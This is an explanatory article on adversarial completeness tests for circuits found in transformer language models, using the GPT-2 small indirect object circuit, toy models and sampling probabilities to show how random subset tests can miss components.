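# Adversarial completeness tests for circuits in transformer language models

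## Circuits, ablation and the indirect object task

In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the parts of a trained neural network compute its outputs, a circuit is a small set of components that together perform one task. Researchers who propose a circuit claim that its components perform the task and that they include everything the model uses for it. A completeness test checks the second claim. The tester removes some of the circuit's components from both the circuit and the full model, then compares how well each still performs the task. If the full model still succeeds and the damaged circuit fails, the circuit is missing components that the model can use for the task. The test is adversarial when the tester searches for the removals that produce the largest difference in performance.

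*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the adversarial completeness test along with a 26-component circuit for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) calls this the most studied language model circuit. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the most common benchmark for methods that locate a model's mechanisms.

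### Heads, components and circuits

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. It takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token. Each token position has a vector, and every layer adds its results to these vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream.

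Each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers has two stages. The first consists of 12 attention heads working in parallel, which makes 144 heads in the whole model. For each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, reads from the residual stream mostly where the weights are high (the head "attends" to those tokens), and adds a linear transformation of what it has read to the stream at the current position. Heads are the only parts of the model that move information from one token to another. The second stage is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Wang and colleagues put the model's parameter count orders of magnitude below that of the leading models of 2022.

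Heads are convenient to study because each adds a separate output to the residual stream, so an experimenter can overwrite one head's output and run the rest of the model from there. Wang and colleagues describe the whole model as a graph $M$, whose nodes are components such as heads and whose edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another. A circuit $C$ is a part of that graph, and for a completeness test we can treat it as a subset of the components.

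Researchers can define circuits in terms of components of different sizes. Some have used whole layers, single neurons, or learned features that may spread over many neurons. Wang and colleagues use attention heads and specify the token positions at which each head matters, so a head can belong to the circuit at one position in the sentence but not at the others. Their circuit contains 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs.

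### The task

The task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John is the subject (S). S1 and S2 are the two occurrences of John's name, and END is the last token, where the model makes its prediction. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Each of these is a single token, so sentences from the same template line up token by token. The indirect object can come before or after the subject in the first clause. They write $p_{\mathrm{IOI}}$ for the resulting distribution of sentences.

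A simple procedure completes all these sentences correctly: it finds the names, drops the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim their circuit does roughly this.

They measure performance by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, so a positive value means that the model ranks "Mary" above "John". Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averages 3.56 and prefers the right name 99.3% of the time. Since a difference of logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The model gives the right name a probability of only 49% on average, because many other words could follow "gave a drink to", but the logit difference compares only the two names.

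### Running a circuit on its own

To see what a circuit does alone, researchers have to switch off the rest of the model. They do this by ablation, which means overwriting a component's output to remove the information in it. Wang and colleagues call this "knockout". Researchers must also choose what to replace the output with.

Wang and colleagues rejected zero ablation, which replaces a head's output with zeros, because zero is an arbitrary value. If a head's output has a constant part, later components may depend on it much as they would on a built-in offset, and removing it would then damage them for reasons unrelated to the task. They also found the results of zero ablation noisy in practice.

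"Interpretability in the Wild" used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of sentences. Averaging preserves information that is constant across the set and removes information that varies, so the choice of set determines what the ablation removes. The reference sentences come from a distribution called $p_{\mathrm{ABC}}$, which uses the same templates as the task but with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". Because no name repeats, these sentences have no correct answer.

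Averaging a head's output over such sentences has three consequences.

- The identity of the names disappears, since they differ from sentence to sentence.
- So does the fact that a name occurs twice. An average over the task's own sentences would have failed here: every sentence in $p_{\mathrm{IOI}}$ repeats a name, so that fact is constant there and would have survived.
- The grammar stays, along with the general expectation that a name comes next. To protect it, Wang and colleagues averaged separately within each template, because the fifth token of one template may be a verb and the fifth token of another a conjunction.

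To run the circuit alone, the experimenter first runs the full model on $p_{\mathrm{ABC}}$ sentences and stores each head's average output at each position, separately for each template. The experimenter then runs the model on a sentence from the actual task, replacing what each head outside the circuit would add to the residual stream with its stored average. Heads inside the circuit compute normally from the modified stream. Finally, the experimenter measures the logit difference.

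In all their tests of the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads, so the MLP layers run intact in both the full model and the "isolated" circuit. The MLPs do matter for the task. In a side experiment, ablating every MLP after the first layer lowered the average logit difference to −1.1, meaning the model favoured the wrong name. The circuit tests can reveal a missing head, but they cannot reveal a missing MLP because they leave every MLP in place.

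Mean ablation also assumes a view of which parts of the task the circuit should cover. According to Miller and colleagues, someone who wants to include the machinery that works out that a name comes next should ablate with zeros, while someone who takes that as given and wants only the choice between names should ablate with means. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that no actual sentence produces the average output. They instead copy in the head's output from one particular $p_{\mathrm{ABC}}$ sentence, which Miller and colleagues call resample ablation.

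### The 26 heads

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by working backwards from the output. They first looked for heads whose output directly changes the logits, then for heads that influence those, and so on towards the input. They sorted the heads into seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Number | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|---|
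| Duplicate Token | 3 | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At S2, attend to S1 and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Previous Token | 2 | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the subject's name to the token after S1 |
| Induction | 4 | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At S2, attend to the token after S1 and signal the repetition by this second route |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At END, pick up the signal from S2 and steer the Name Movers away from the subject |
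| Name Mover | 3 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At END, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | 10.7, 11.10 | Do the same with the opposite sign, lowering the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little normally, but take over when the Name Movers are gone |

In the example sentence, the early heads detect at the second "John" that the name has already appeared. The S-Inhibition heads carry that result to the end of the sentence. There the Name Movers, which would otherwise divide their attention between the two names, attend mainly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

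The evidence for the labels varies in strength. It is strong for the Name Movers. When Wang and colleagues simulated a head attending fully to a name, the name was among the top five logits in more than 95% of cases for Name Movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The classification of heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 is less certain because their attention is spread over several tokens, and Wang and colleagues call them "fuzzy". They also list checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction heads that they skipped for lack of time.

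The Negative Name Movers are the oddest part of the circuit because they work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that such heads limit the model's loss when it makes confident mistakes. Because of them, removing heads in a test can raise performance as well as lower it. Ablating both Negative Name Movers raises the circuit's average logit difference from about 3.1 to 4.07.

The abstract in the conference listing for Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023), *Interpretability in the Wild*, gives the number of heads as 28, but the paper's full table has 26. The task alone does not fix the circuit's size. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer, meaning that swapping in those heads' activations from a second sentence makes the model give the second sentence's answer. In GPT-2 small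 they needed three heads. Which heads carry the answer is a narrower question than how the model arrives at it, and it leads to a much smaller circuit.

### Faithfulness

Write $F(C)$ for the average logit difference over the task's sentences when the circuit $C$ runs alone:

$$F(C) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim p_{\mathrm{IOI}}}\left[f(C(X);X)\right]$$

Here $C(X)$ is the logits that the circuit produces on sentence $X$, and $f$ takes the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The same notation applies to any ablated version of the model and to the full model $M$, for which $F(M) = 3.56$. A circuit is faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, meaning that it performs about as well as the full model. Wang and colleagues report a gap of 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, which is 13% of 3.56. The circuit therefore recovers 87% of the model's performance while 118 of the 144 heads are ablated everywhere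 and the other 26 are ablated at every position where the circuit does not use them.

That figure depends on how the ablation is done. Miller and colleagues repeated the measurement with small, reasonable changes to the method. The score fell when they used resample ablation instead of mean ablation, and also when they ablated the heads outside the circuit at every position, ignoring the positions that the circuit specifies. When they ablated individual connections between components instead of whole outputs, which is arguably closer to the circuit as Wang and colleagues drew it, the median score rose well above 100%. Vaidvanathan and colleagues took their replacement outputs from single $p_{\mathrm{ABC}}$ sentences, applied them at all positions, and got a gap of 1.44, compared with 0.46 in the original.

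The gap compares two means, so sentences on which the circuit overshoots the model can cancel sentences on which it falls short. Miller and colleagues found a lot of this cancellation and concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual sentences. Scores for single sentences had an interquartile range of up to 50%, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Any other test built on $F$ has the same weakness.

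Even if the measurement were perfect and the gap exactly zero, the circuit might not contain everything the model uses. Wang and colleagues give the example of an imaginary model with two identical mechanisms, $C_1$ and $C_2$, that share no components and run in parallel. Either one is enough to produce the right answer. A researcher who has found only $C_1$ tests it by ablating everything else, including $C_2$. $C_1$ still performs the task, so $F(C_1) = F(M)$. $C_1$ is therefore perfectly faithful, even though it leaves out $C_2$.

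Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. As a baseline, Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit of 13 heads, with no Backup or Negative Name Movers and only the clearer members of some other classes. Its faithfulness gap is 0.1, which is smaller than the full circuit's even though it leaves out half the heads.

Running a circuit alone cannot reveal its substitutes, because it switches off everything that could do the circuit's job. In the imaginary model, $C_2$ can be found only by ablating $C_1$ in the full model and seeing that the model still performs the task. The completeness criterion requires this kind of comparison.

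## The completeness criterion and its score

Wang and colleagues call a circuit $C$ complete if, for every subset $K \subseteq C$, the incompleteness score

$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|$$

is small. $F$ is still the average logit difference, and $K$ can be anything from the empty set to the whole circuit. A $K$ with a large score is a witness set, because it shows that the circuit fails the criterion.

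Each score compares two runs. To get $F(M \setminus K)$, the tester ablates the components in $K$ and lets the rest of the model compute normally. To get $F(C \setminus K)$, the tester ablates both $K$ and everything outside the circuit. Since $K$ is ablated in both runs, the score measures how much the outside components change performance once $K$ is gone. As in the faithfulness test, "outside" includes the circuit's own heads at positions where the circuit does not use them, and the MLPs stay intact.

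Because the score uses an absolute value, components outside the circuit count whether they help or hurt performance. A circuit therefore fails whether it outperforms or underperforms the model.

Wang and colleagues set no threshold for "small". They treat their own circuit's faithfulness gap of 0.46 as evidence for the circuit, so any threshold consistent with their reading must be above 0.46.

The completeness score, like the faithfulness gap, can be small because differences on individual sentences cancel out. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for this kind of failure by removing nothing from the circuit and searching for the sentences on which its whole next-token distribution diverged most from the model's. On some ordinary sentences from its own task, the indirect object circuit did not behave like the model. The completeness criterion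 takes the worst case over subsets but the average over sentences, so a circuit could pass it and still have this fault.

### Two parallel mechanisms

The completeness criterion detects what the faithfulness test misses in the imaginary model with two parallel mechanisms, $C_1$ and $C_2$. If the circuit is $C_1$ and $K = C_1$, removing $K$ from the circuit leaves nothing, so the circuit fails the task, while removing $K$ from the model leaves $C_2$, so the model still succeeds. The score is therefore as large as the model's whole performance, and $C_1$ is incomplete.

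This case is easy because every nonempty $K$ is a witness set. Wang and colleagues describe each mechanism as serial, meaning that it breaks if any one of its components is missing. Ablating any single component of $C_1$ therefore stops the circuit, while $C_2$ still works in the model.

They doubt that training would produce two perfectly redundant mechanisms. They think redundancy is more likely when researchers study a single task, which is only part of what the model learned to do.

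### The smallest and largest K

If $K$ is empty, the score becomes $|F(C) - F(M)|$, which is the faithfulness gap. A complete circuit is therefore always faithful. Some later work uses "complete" to mean little more than faithful. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) calls a circuit complete after running it alone and removing the heads outside it in groups of layers, without removing any of the circuit's own heads.

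If $K$ is the whole circuit, the score becomes $|F(\varnothing) - F(M \setminus C)|$, which compares a model with every head ablated to a model that has lost only the circuit. For the indirect object task, the first term is about zero. With every head ablated, the vector at the last token no longer depends on the names in the sentence, and Wang and colleagues drew both names at random from the same list, so neither has an advantage on average. The score is therefore about $|F(M \setminus C)|$, the performance of the model without the circuit.

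In the complement test, the experimenter ablates the circuit and checks that performance collapses. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, defines completeness as the size of this drop.

The two extreme choices of $K$ correspond to simpler properties. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, call a circuit sufficient if adding it to some minimal part of the model, which may be empty, produces the behaviour, and necessary if ablating it from the model removes the behaviour. When the minimal part is empty, the check at $K = \varnothing$ tests sufficiency and the check at $K = C$ tests necessity. The completeness criterion also checks every other subset of $C$.

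The whole model trivially passes at every $K$, because the two runs are identical when $C = M$. Wang and colleagues therefore pair completeness with a minimality criterion, which requires every component $v$ of the circuit to affect $F$ substantially in at least one damaged version of the circuit. That is, for every $v$ there must be some $K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

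### A model with four components

A small example shows why the subsets in between matter. Suppose a model has four components, $M = \{S, N_1, N_2, B\}$. It succeeds ($F = 1$) if $S$ and at least one of $N_1$, $N_2$ and $B$ are present, and fails ($F = 0$) otherwise. We can think of $S$ as an S-Inhibition head, $N_1$ and $N_2$ as Name Movers, and $B$ as a Backup Name Mover.

A researcher has found $C = \{S, N_1, N_2\}$ and missed $B$. The circuit has three components, so there are eight subsets to test.

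| $K$ | Left in the circuit | $F(C \setminus K)$ | Left in the model | $F(M \setminus K)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\varnothing$ | $S, N_1, N_2$ | 1 | $S, N_1, N_2, B$ | 1 | 0 |
| $\{S\}$ | $N_1, N_2$ | 0 | $N_1, N_2, B$ | 0 | 0 |
| $\{N_1\}$ | $S, N_2$ | 1 | $S, N_2, B$ | 1 | 0 |
| $\{N_2\}$ | $S, N_1$ | 1 | $S, N_1, B$ | 1 | 0 |
| $\{S, N_1\}$ | $N_2$ | 0 | $N_2, B$ | 0 | 0 |
| $\{S, N_2\}$ | $N_1$ | 0 | $N_1, B$ | 0 | 0 |
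| $\{N_1, N_2\}$ | $S$ | 0 | $S, B$ | 1 | **1** |
| $\{S, N_1, N_2\}$ | nothing | 0 | $B$ | 0 | 0 |

Only $K = \{N_1, N_2\}$ exposes the missing component. If $K$ leaves $S$ and at least one of $N_1$ and $N_2$ in place, the circuit can still do the task and $B$ makes no difference. If $K$ includes $S$, both runs fail, because $B$ cannot work without $S$. A witness set for a missing backup has to remove everything the backup can replace and keep everything the backup relies on. A random subset of this circuit is the witness set one time in eight, and the odds can be much worse in larger circuits.

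The circuit scores 0 at both extremes. It is perfectly faithful, and removing all of it from the model destroys performance, so those two tests alone would not reveal a problem. The complement test would have detected $C_2$ in the earlier example because $C_2$ does not depend on $C_1$. It misses $B$ because $B$ depends on $S$, which is part of the circuit.

GPT-2 small has a similar dependence. When Wang and colleagues ablated all four S-Inhibition heads in their circuit, the circuit's logit difference fell from about 3.1 to 0.24, although all the Name Movers and Backup Name Movers remained. A $K$ that includes the S-Inhibition heads therefore leaves the backup heads with little useful input.

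### Why a search can refute completeness but not prove it

The number of subsets doubles with each added component. A circuit of 26 heads has $2^{26} = 67{,}108{,}864$ subsets, and testing each one requires computing two averages over the task's sentences. At one second per subset, a single machine would need a little over two years. Wang and colleagues call the full search computationally intractable and sample subsets instead.

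A full search is infeasible with finer components. Chang and Bergen looked for small sets of individual parameters that, with all others set to zero, predict the next token from the current token alone. The set they analysed in GPT-2 small has 904,866 parameters, so the number of its subsets has more than 270,000 digits. They settled for sufficiency and necessity, and acknowledge that their sets may be incomplete because other parameters might make the same predictions.

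Completeness is a claim about every subset $K$, so one counterexample refutes it, while low scores prove it only if the tester has tried every subset. In the four-component model, someone could try seven of the eight subsets, find a score of 0 each time, and still be wrong that the circuit is complete.

The tester also generally can't skip subsets by reasoning from those already tested. In the table, $\{N_1\}$ scores 0, adding $N_2$ raises the score to 1, and adding $S$ as well brings it back to 0. A low score for one subset therefore doesn't imply low scores for the sets that contain it or the sets inside it. If scores could only rise as $K$ grew, testing $K = C$ would be enough.

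A failed test comes with a particular $K$ that anyone can ablate again to check the result. A pass means only that a particular search found no witness set, so its strength as evidence depends on how thorough the search was.

### Objections to the formula

Wang and colleagues also say in words that a complete circuit contains all the components the model uses for the task, but their formula does not quite express this. In the LessWrong post *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Iván Arcuschin and a coauthor who signs as Niels point out several mismatches between the description and the formula. They wrote the post in the winter 2023–24 cohort of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, which trains AI safety researchers.

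#### Faithfulness is part of completeness

Niels and Iván would like separate criteria to measure separate things. Because $K = \varnothing$ is one of the subsets, an unfaithful circuit is automatically incomplete, and its completeness score may add nothing to what the researcher already knew. Their objection to the formula is correct but matters little in practice, since a researcher can report the score at $K = \varnothing$ separately from the largest score at any other $K$.

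Taking faithfulness out of the formula would do more harm. One way to do it is to compare how much performance the circuit and the model each lose when the tester removes $K$. We can try this on the post's toy model, in which component $A$ does the first half of the task and $B_1$ does the second, with $B_2$ taking over if $B_1$ is removed. A network scores 1 for doing both halves, 0.5 for one and 0 for neither.

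The circuit $\{B_1, B_2\}$ lacks $A$, the only component that does half the task. Removing $B_1$ or $B_2$ alone lowers neither the circuit's score nor the model's, and removing both lowers each score by 0.5. The drops match for every $K$, so the incomplete circuit would pass a test that compares drops. The original formula detects the missing component at $K = \varnothing$, where the circuit scores 0.5 and the model scores 1. Niels and Iván remark that a relative version of completeness would pass circuits that are clearly incomplete.

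Their table marks the empty circuit as complete, but this depends on reading their condition $K \subset C$ as a strict subset. The empty circuit then has no $K$ to test and passes by default. Wang and colleagues write $K \subseteq C$, which allows $K = \varnothing$, so the empty circuit scores $|0 - 1| = 1$ and fails.

Whether the complement test, $K = C$, finds a missing component depends on how $F$ assigns credit. In the same toy model, the circuit $\{A, B_1\}$ is missing the backup $B_2$. Removing the whole circuit from the model leaves $B_2$, which still scores 0.5 for its half of the task, so the test exposes the omission. In the four-component model, $B$ scores nothing without $S$, so the same test misses $B$.

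#### The test never adds a component

The formula only removes parts of the circuit. Niels and Iván object that it therefore cannot detect whether adding a component would improve the circuit, which they expect to be the main purpose of a completeness test.

The tester never runs the circuit with one extra component, but the comparison run, $M \setminus K$, contains every outside component at once. The test can therefore detect that something outside the circuit makes a difference, as it does for $B$ in the four-component model. It cannot identify the component responsible. For that, the tester would have to start from the damaged circuit and restore outside components one at a time, or in groups, until performance returns. In the four-component model, adding $B$ to $S$, the part of the circuit that remains, restores performance.

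#### A circuit can pass after losing a component

The oddest result in the post comes from a model that adds up the outputs of three components, $A$, $+1$ and $-1$. Component $A$ performs the task perfectly, and the other two always output the constants 1 and −1. Niels and Iván assume zero ablation, so removing a constant replaces it with 0. When $A$ and both constants are present, the constants cancel and the model succeeds. If only one constant is present, the model fails. Without $A$ it always fails.

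Only the full model and $A$ alone succeed. The table shows how the formula applies to the circuits $\{A, +1\}$ and $\{A\}$.

| Circuit | $K$ | $F(C \setminus K)$ | $F(M \setminus K)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{A, +1\}$ | $\varnothing$ | $\{A, +1\}$: 0 | $\{A, +1, -1\}$: 1 | **1** |
| $\{A, +1\}$ | $\{A\}$ | $\{+1\}$: 0 | $\{+1, -1\}$: 0 | 0 |
| $\{A, +1\}$ | $\{+1\}$ | $\{A\}$: 1 | $\{A, -1\}$: 0 | **1** |
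| $\{A, +1\}$ | $\{A, +1\}$ | nothing: 0 | $\{-1\}$: 0 | 0 |
| $\{A\}$ | $\varnothing$ | $\{A\}$: 1 | $\{A, +1, -1\}$: 1 | 0 |
| $\{A\}$ | $\{A\}$ | nothing: 0 | $\{+1, -1\}$: 0 | 0 |

The circuit $\{A, +1\}$ fails, but deleting $+1$ gives $\{A\}$, which passes. Niels and Iván find this counterintuitive because "incomplete" suggests that something is missing, yet removing $+1$ fixes the circuit.

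Whether this is a fault depends on what completeness means. If it means that the circuit and the model behave alike under the same ablations, both verdicts are correct, because $\{A, +1\}$ behaves differently from the model and $\{A\}$ behaves like it. The example is a problem only if a pass is taken as proof that the circuit contains every component the model uses.

Chang and Bergen make that stronger reading precise. They count a component of the model as relevant if changing it affects the behaviour in at least one ablated version of the model, and they call a circuit complete if it includes every relevant component. If a circuit is complete, we can start from $M \setminus K$ and remove the components outside the circuit one at a time without ever changing the behaviour. The last removal leaves $C \setminus K$, so the score is 0 for every $K$. A nonzero score therefore always means that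 the circuit lacks a relevant component.

A large score is evidence that the circuit is missing something, but even a full search that found no large score would not show that the circuit contains everything relevant. For example, $\{A\}$ passes at every $K$ but contains neither $+1$ nor $-1$. Both constants are relevant, because once a tester has removed $-1$ from the model, removing $+1$ as well turns failure into success. The tester may only remove components that belong to the circuit, so while testing $\{A\}$ they can never remove one constant and keep the other.

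### Dependence on the ablation and the choice of components

The example with the two constants relies on zero ablation. Mean ablation leaves a constant as it is, so removing $+1$ would change nothing, and $\{A, +1\}$ would pass.

Niels and Iván argue that the example also works when the pair is not perfectly constant. Under mean ablation, it works only to the extent that the outputs vary. Two components that output $x$ and $-x$, where $x$ changes a lot from sentence to sentence, would reproduce the problem, because ablating one would leave the other's variation uncancelled.

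The result also depends on what the researcher counts as one component. Suppose the researcher treats the two constants as a single component, $O$, which always outputs 0. Then $\{A, +1\}$ is no longer a possible circuit, and $O$ is not relevant because it never affects the behaviour. The circuit $\{A\}$ now contains every relevant component, although the model computes the same thing as before.

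Niels and Iván make this point about minimality. The full model passes Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion when the constants are separate, because removing either one alone breaks the model, but fails when they are merged, because removing $O$ has no effect. They suggest checking every subset of components for minimality, instead of one component at a time. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) similarly calls a faithful circuit subset-minimal if removing any group of its components makes it unfaithful. By this stricter standard, the full model is not minimal even with the constants separate, since removing both leaves $\{A\}$, which still performs the task.

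## Random and class-based subsets, and what they miss

The 26-head circuit has 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues chose some at random, formed others from functional classes of heads, and built the rest with a greedy search that adds one head at a time to raise the incompleteness score. Random and class-based subsets take little compute because they need no search. They all gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete, but the greedy search found subsets with large scores.

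### Two cheap ways to choose K

Wang and colleagues drew ten subsets $K$ uniformly at random from all subsets of the circuit, which is equivalent to ablating each of the 26 heads with probability 1/2. They plotted each $K$ as a point, with $F(C \setminus K)$ on the horizontal axis and $F(M \setminus K)$ on the vertical axis. The vertical distance from a point to the diagonal is the incompleteness score, so the points for a complete circuit all lie close to the diagonal.

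Random draws don't depend on any theory of what the heads do, so mislabelling even half the circuit doesn't affect which subsets are drawn.

The class-based method uses the labels to set $K$ to one whole class, such as the three Name Movers. The circuit should do badly without a key class, but the model may still do well if heads outside the circuit can compensate.

Removing a whole class of heads is based on a guess that its members can stand in for one another. The four-component model in the previous section showed that exposing a backup requires removing every head it can replace and keeping the heads it relies on. If the guess is right, removing one class and leaving the others in place does both.

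Wang and colleagues discovered the Backup Name Movers with this kind of removal. Because most classes had several heads, they suspected the model contained more copies and ablated all three Name Movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then searched again for heads that directly affect the logits, and kept the eight that changed the logit difference by more than 2% and belonged to no other class.

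The Name Mover class is a weak test of the finished circuit. The eight backup heads are in the circuit because they took over when the Name Movers were ablated, so we should expect a small score at $K = \{\text{Name Movers}\}$.

### How often a random draw removes the right heads

Wang and colleagues give no probabilities for their random draws. The probabilities below follow from the sampling rule, the class sizes and a few simplifying assumptions.

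Suppose a witness set must remove all of $k$ interchangeable heads and keep all of $m$ heads that the missing substitute depends on. A uniform draw removes each head with probability one half, independently of the others, so

$$P(\text{a draw meets both conditions}) = 2^{-k} \times 2^{-m} = 2^{-(k+m)}.$$

In the four-component model, $k = 2$ and $m = 1$, which gives the 1 in 8 found by listing the subsets.

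The published circuit without its eight Backup Name Movers has 18 heads. A random draw exposes the omission only if it removes the three Name Movers and keeps the four S-Inhibition heads, which has probability $2^{-7}$, or 1 in 128. The probability that at least one of ten draws does this is $1 - (127/128)^{10}$, about 7.5%. Reaching a 50% chance takes 89 draws, and reaching 95% takes 382.

Random draws become less likely to find a missing head as the circuit becomes more complete. If the circuit already contains the eight backup heads and is missing a ninth, a draw may have to remove all eleven known heads that can do the same job. The probability that a draw succeeds then falls to $2^{-15}$, or 1 in 32,768, and ten draws would find the ninth head about 0.03% of the time.

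These figures wrongly assume that heads are all-or-nothing. When Wang and colleagues left the circuit only one of its four S-Inhibition heads, the logit difference was between 0.43 and 1.01, depending on which one remained, compared with 0.24 with none and about 3.1 with all four. If three S-Inhibition heads were enough to keep the substitutes working, the chance per draw would rise from 1 in 128 to 5 in 128, and at least one of ten draws would succeed about a third of the time.

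Partial redundancy also helps a random test, because a missing backup head may contribute as soon as one Name Mover is removed. Random draws were enough to show that the 13-head naive circuit is incomplete. The formula is a guide to the harder case, where a circuit is nearly complete and the missing heads act only when several others are absent.

### Random subsets are too large

Uniform sampling from a 26-head circuit mostly draws subsets of about 13 heads, because most subsets are about that size. Only 971,712 of the 67,108,864 subsets, or 1.4%, have seven heads or fewer. The four greedy sets that Wang and colleagues list have between four and seven heads. Ten uniform draws have only about a 14% chance of including any subset of seven or fewer heads.

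Size matters because removing half the circuit usually ruins the circuit. Its logit difference falls from about 3.1 to 1.31 or lower if it loses any one of four whole classes: the S-Inhibition, Induction, Duplicate Token or Previous Token heads. The probability that a uniform draw removes at least one of these classes entirely is

$$1 - \tfrac{15}{16} \cdot \tfrac{15}{16} \cdot \tfrac{7}{8} \cdot \tfrac{3}{4} \approx 42\%.$$

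Many of the remaining draws remove most of a class. Heads outside the circuit may depend on the components in $K$, as $B$ depended on $S$ in the four-component model. If the circuit and the full model both score near zero once $K$ is removed, the gap between them is also near zero, no matter which components the circuit is missing.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) reports results that fit this pattern. The study tested a circuit in Llama-7B on recalling which object is in a given box. $F$ is accuracy, so it lies between 0 and 1. The researchers drew ten random subsets and removed each of the circuit's four functional groups. The groups have 72 members in total, counting twice the few heads that belong to two groups.

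| $K$ | Members | Full model without $K$ | Circuit without $K$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (mean of 10 draws) | not given | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Value Fetcher | 40 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Position Transmitter | 7 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Position Detector | 20 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Structure Reader | 5 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

The random subsets leave the circuit at zero and the model at only 0.11, so a score of 0.10 is almost as large as it could be. On its own, that score could indicate modest incompleteness, but it could equally mean that the model retains an ability that the circuit has lost entirely.

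The largest score comes from removing the seven Position Transmitters. If all subsets of the circuit's 72 members were equally likely to be drawn, a subset of seven or fewer would come up about once in three trillion draws.

Size is only part of the explanation. The 40 Value Fetchers outnumber the 36 heads that a uniform draw would remove on average, yet removing them still gives nearly twice the random score. Removing every head with one function exposes substitutes better than removing a similar number of heads spread across all functions. But removing a class can fail as a test in the same way as removing a random subset. Without the Position Detectors, for example, both networks collapse and the score is 0.02.

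Subset size also complicates the comparison between the full indirect object circuit and the naive one. A uniform draw from the 13-head naive circuit ablates 6.5 heads on average, half as many as a draw from the 26-head full circuit. The model is therefore less impaired in tests of the naive circuit, which leaves more room for a gap between the model and the circuit. This difference, rather than the missing heads, may explain some of the naive circuit's worse results under random draws.

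### Missing components that cancel

A circuit can be missing heads that help with the task or heads that hurt it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) says a complete circuit must include both kinds. The method studied there gives each connection an importance score, and the researchers ranked connections by the absolute value of the score so that harmful ones could enter the circuit too.

Heads that hurt task performance are common enough to matter. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, the late-layer heads left out of the circuit reduce performance on balance, and the final set of 189 heads performs better on its own than the full model. The naive indirect object circuit has a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, probably because the effects of its missing heads cancel out. It lacks the two Negative Name Movers, which should make it score higher than the model, but it also lacks eleven other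 heads, most of which improve performance.

Random subsets can miss large gaps when the effects of missing heads cancel. Suppose a circuit is missing sixteen heads, eight that each add 0.1 to the logit difference and eight that each subtract 0.1. With nothing ablated, the gap is zero. If a random $K$ cuts off the inputs of each missing head independently with probability one half, the remaining effects will roughly cancel, and the gap will have a standard deviation of 0.2. A $K$ that cut off the inputs of only the eight heads that subtract would produce a gap of 0.8, four times that standard deviation.

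Cancellation undermines random testing most when a circuit has many small omissions, some with positive effects and some with negative, because a random subset is very unlikely to separate the two kinds. It is less of a problem when only two heads are involved, because many random subsets will ablate one and not the other.

### Ten draws and the worst case

Completeness depends on the worst subset, but ten points near a diagonal describe ordinary ones.

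If 26% of a circuit's subsets were witness sets, ten uniform draws would miss every one of them with probability $0.74^{10}$, about 5%. For a 26-head circuit, ten small scores are therefore compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with more than 17 million witness sets. Ruling out a share above 1% at the same confidence takes 299 draws, all with small scores, and 1% of this circuit's subsets is still 671,000.

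uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso worked out a similar calculation for sentences. They prove a formula for the number of independent samples needed to bound a high percentile of any distribution, so it applies equally to scores over random subsets. With 1,049 samples, for example, the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile with 95% probability.

Their measurements show how far the worst case can be from the average. Over a million pairings of a task sentence with a replacement sentence, the divergence between the indirect object circuit's predictions and the model's had a mean of 5.15, a 95th percentile of 7.99 and a maximum of 14.64. A handful of random pairings would have given a good estimate of the mean but no indication of the maximum. Scores over subsets may be distributed differently, but a tester who reports only their average cannot tell.

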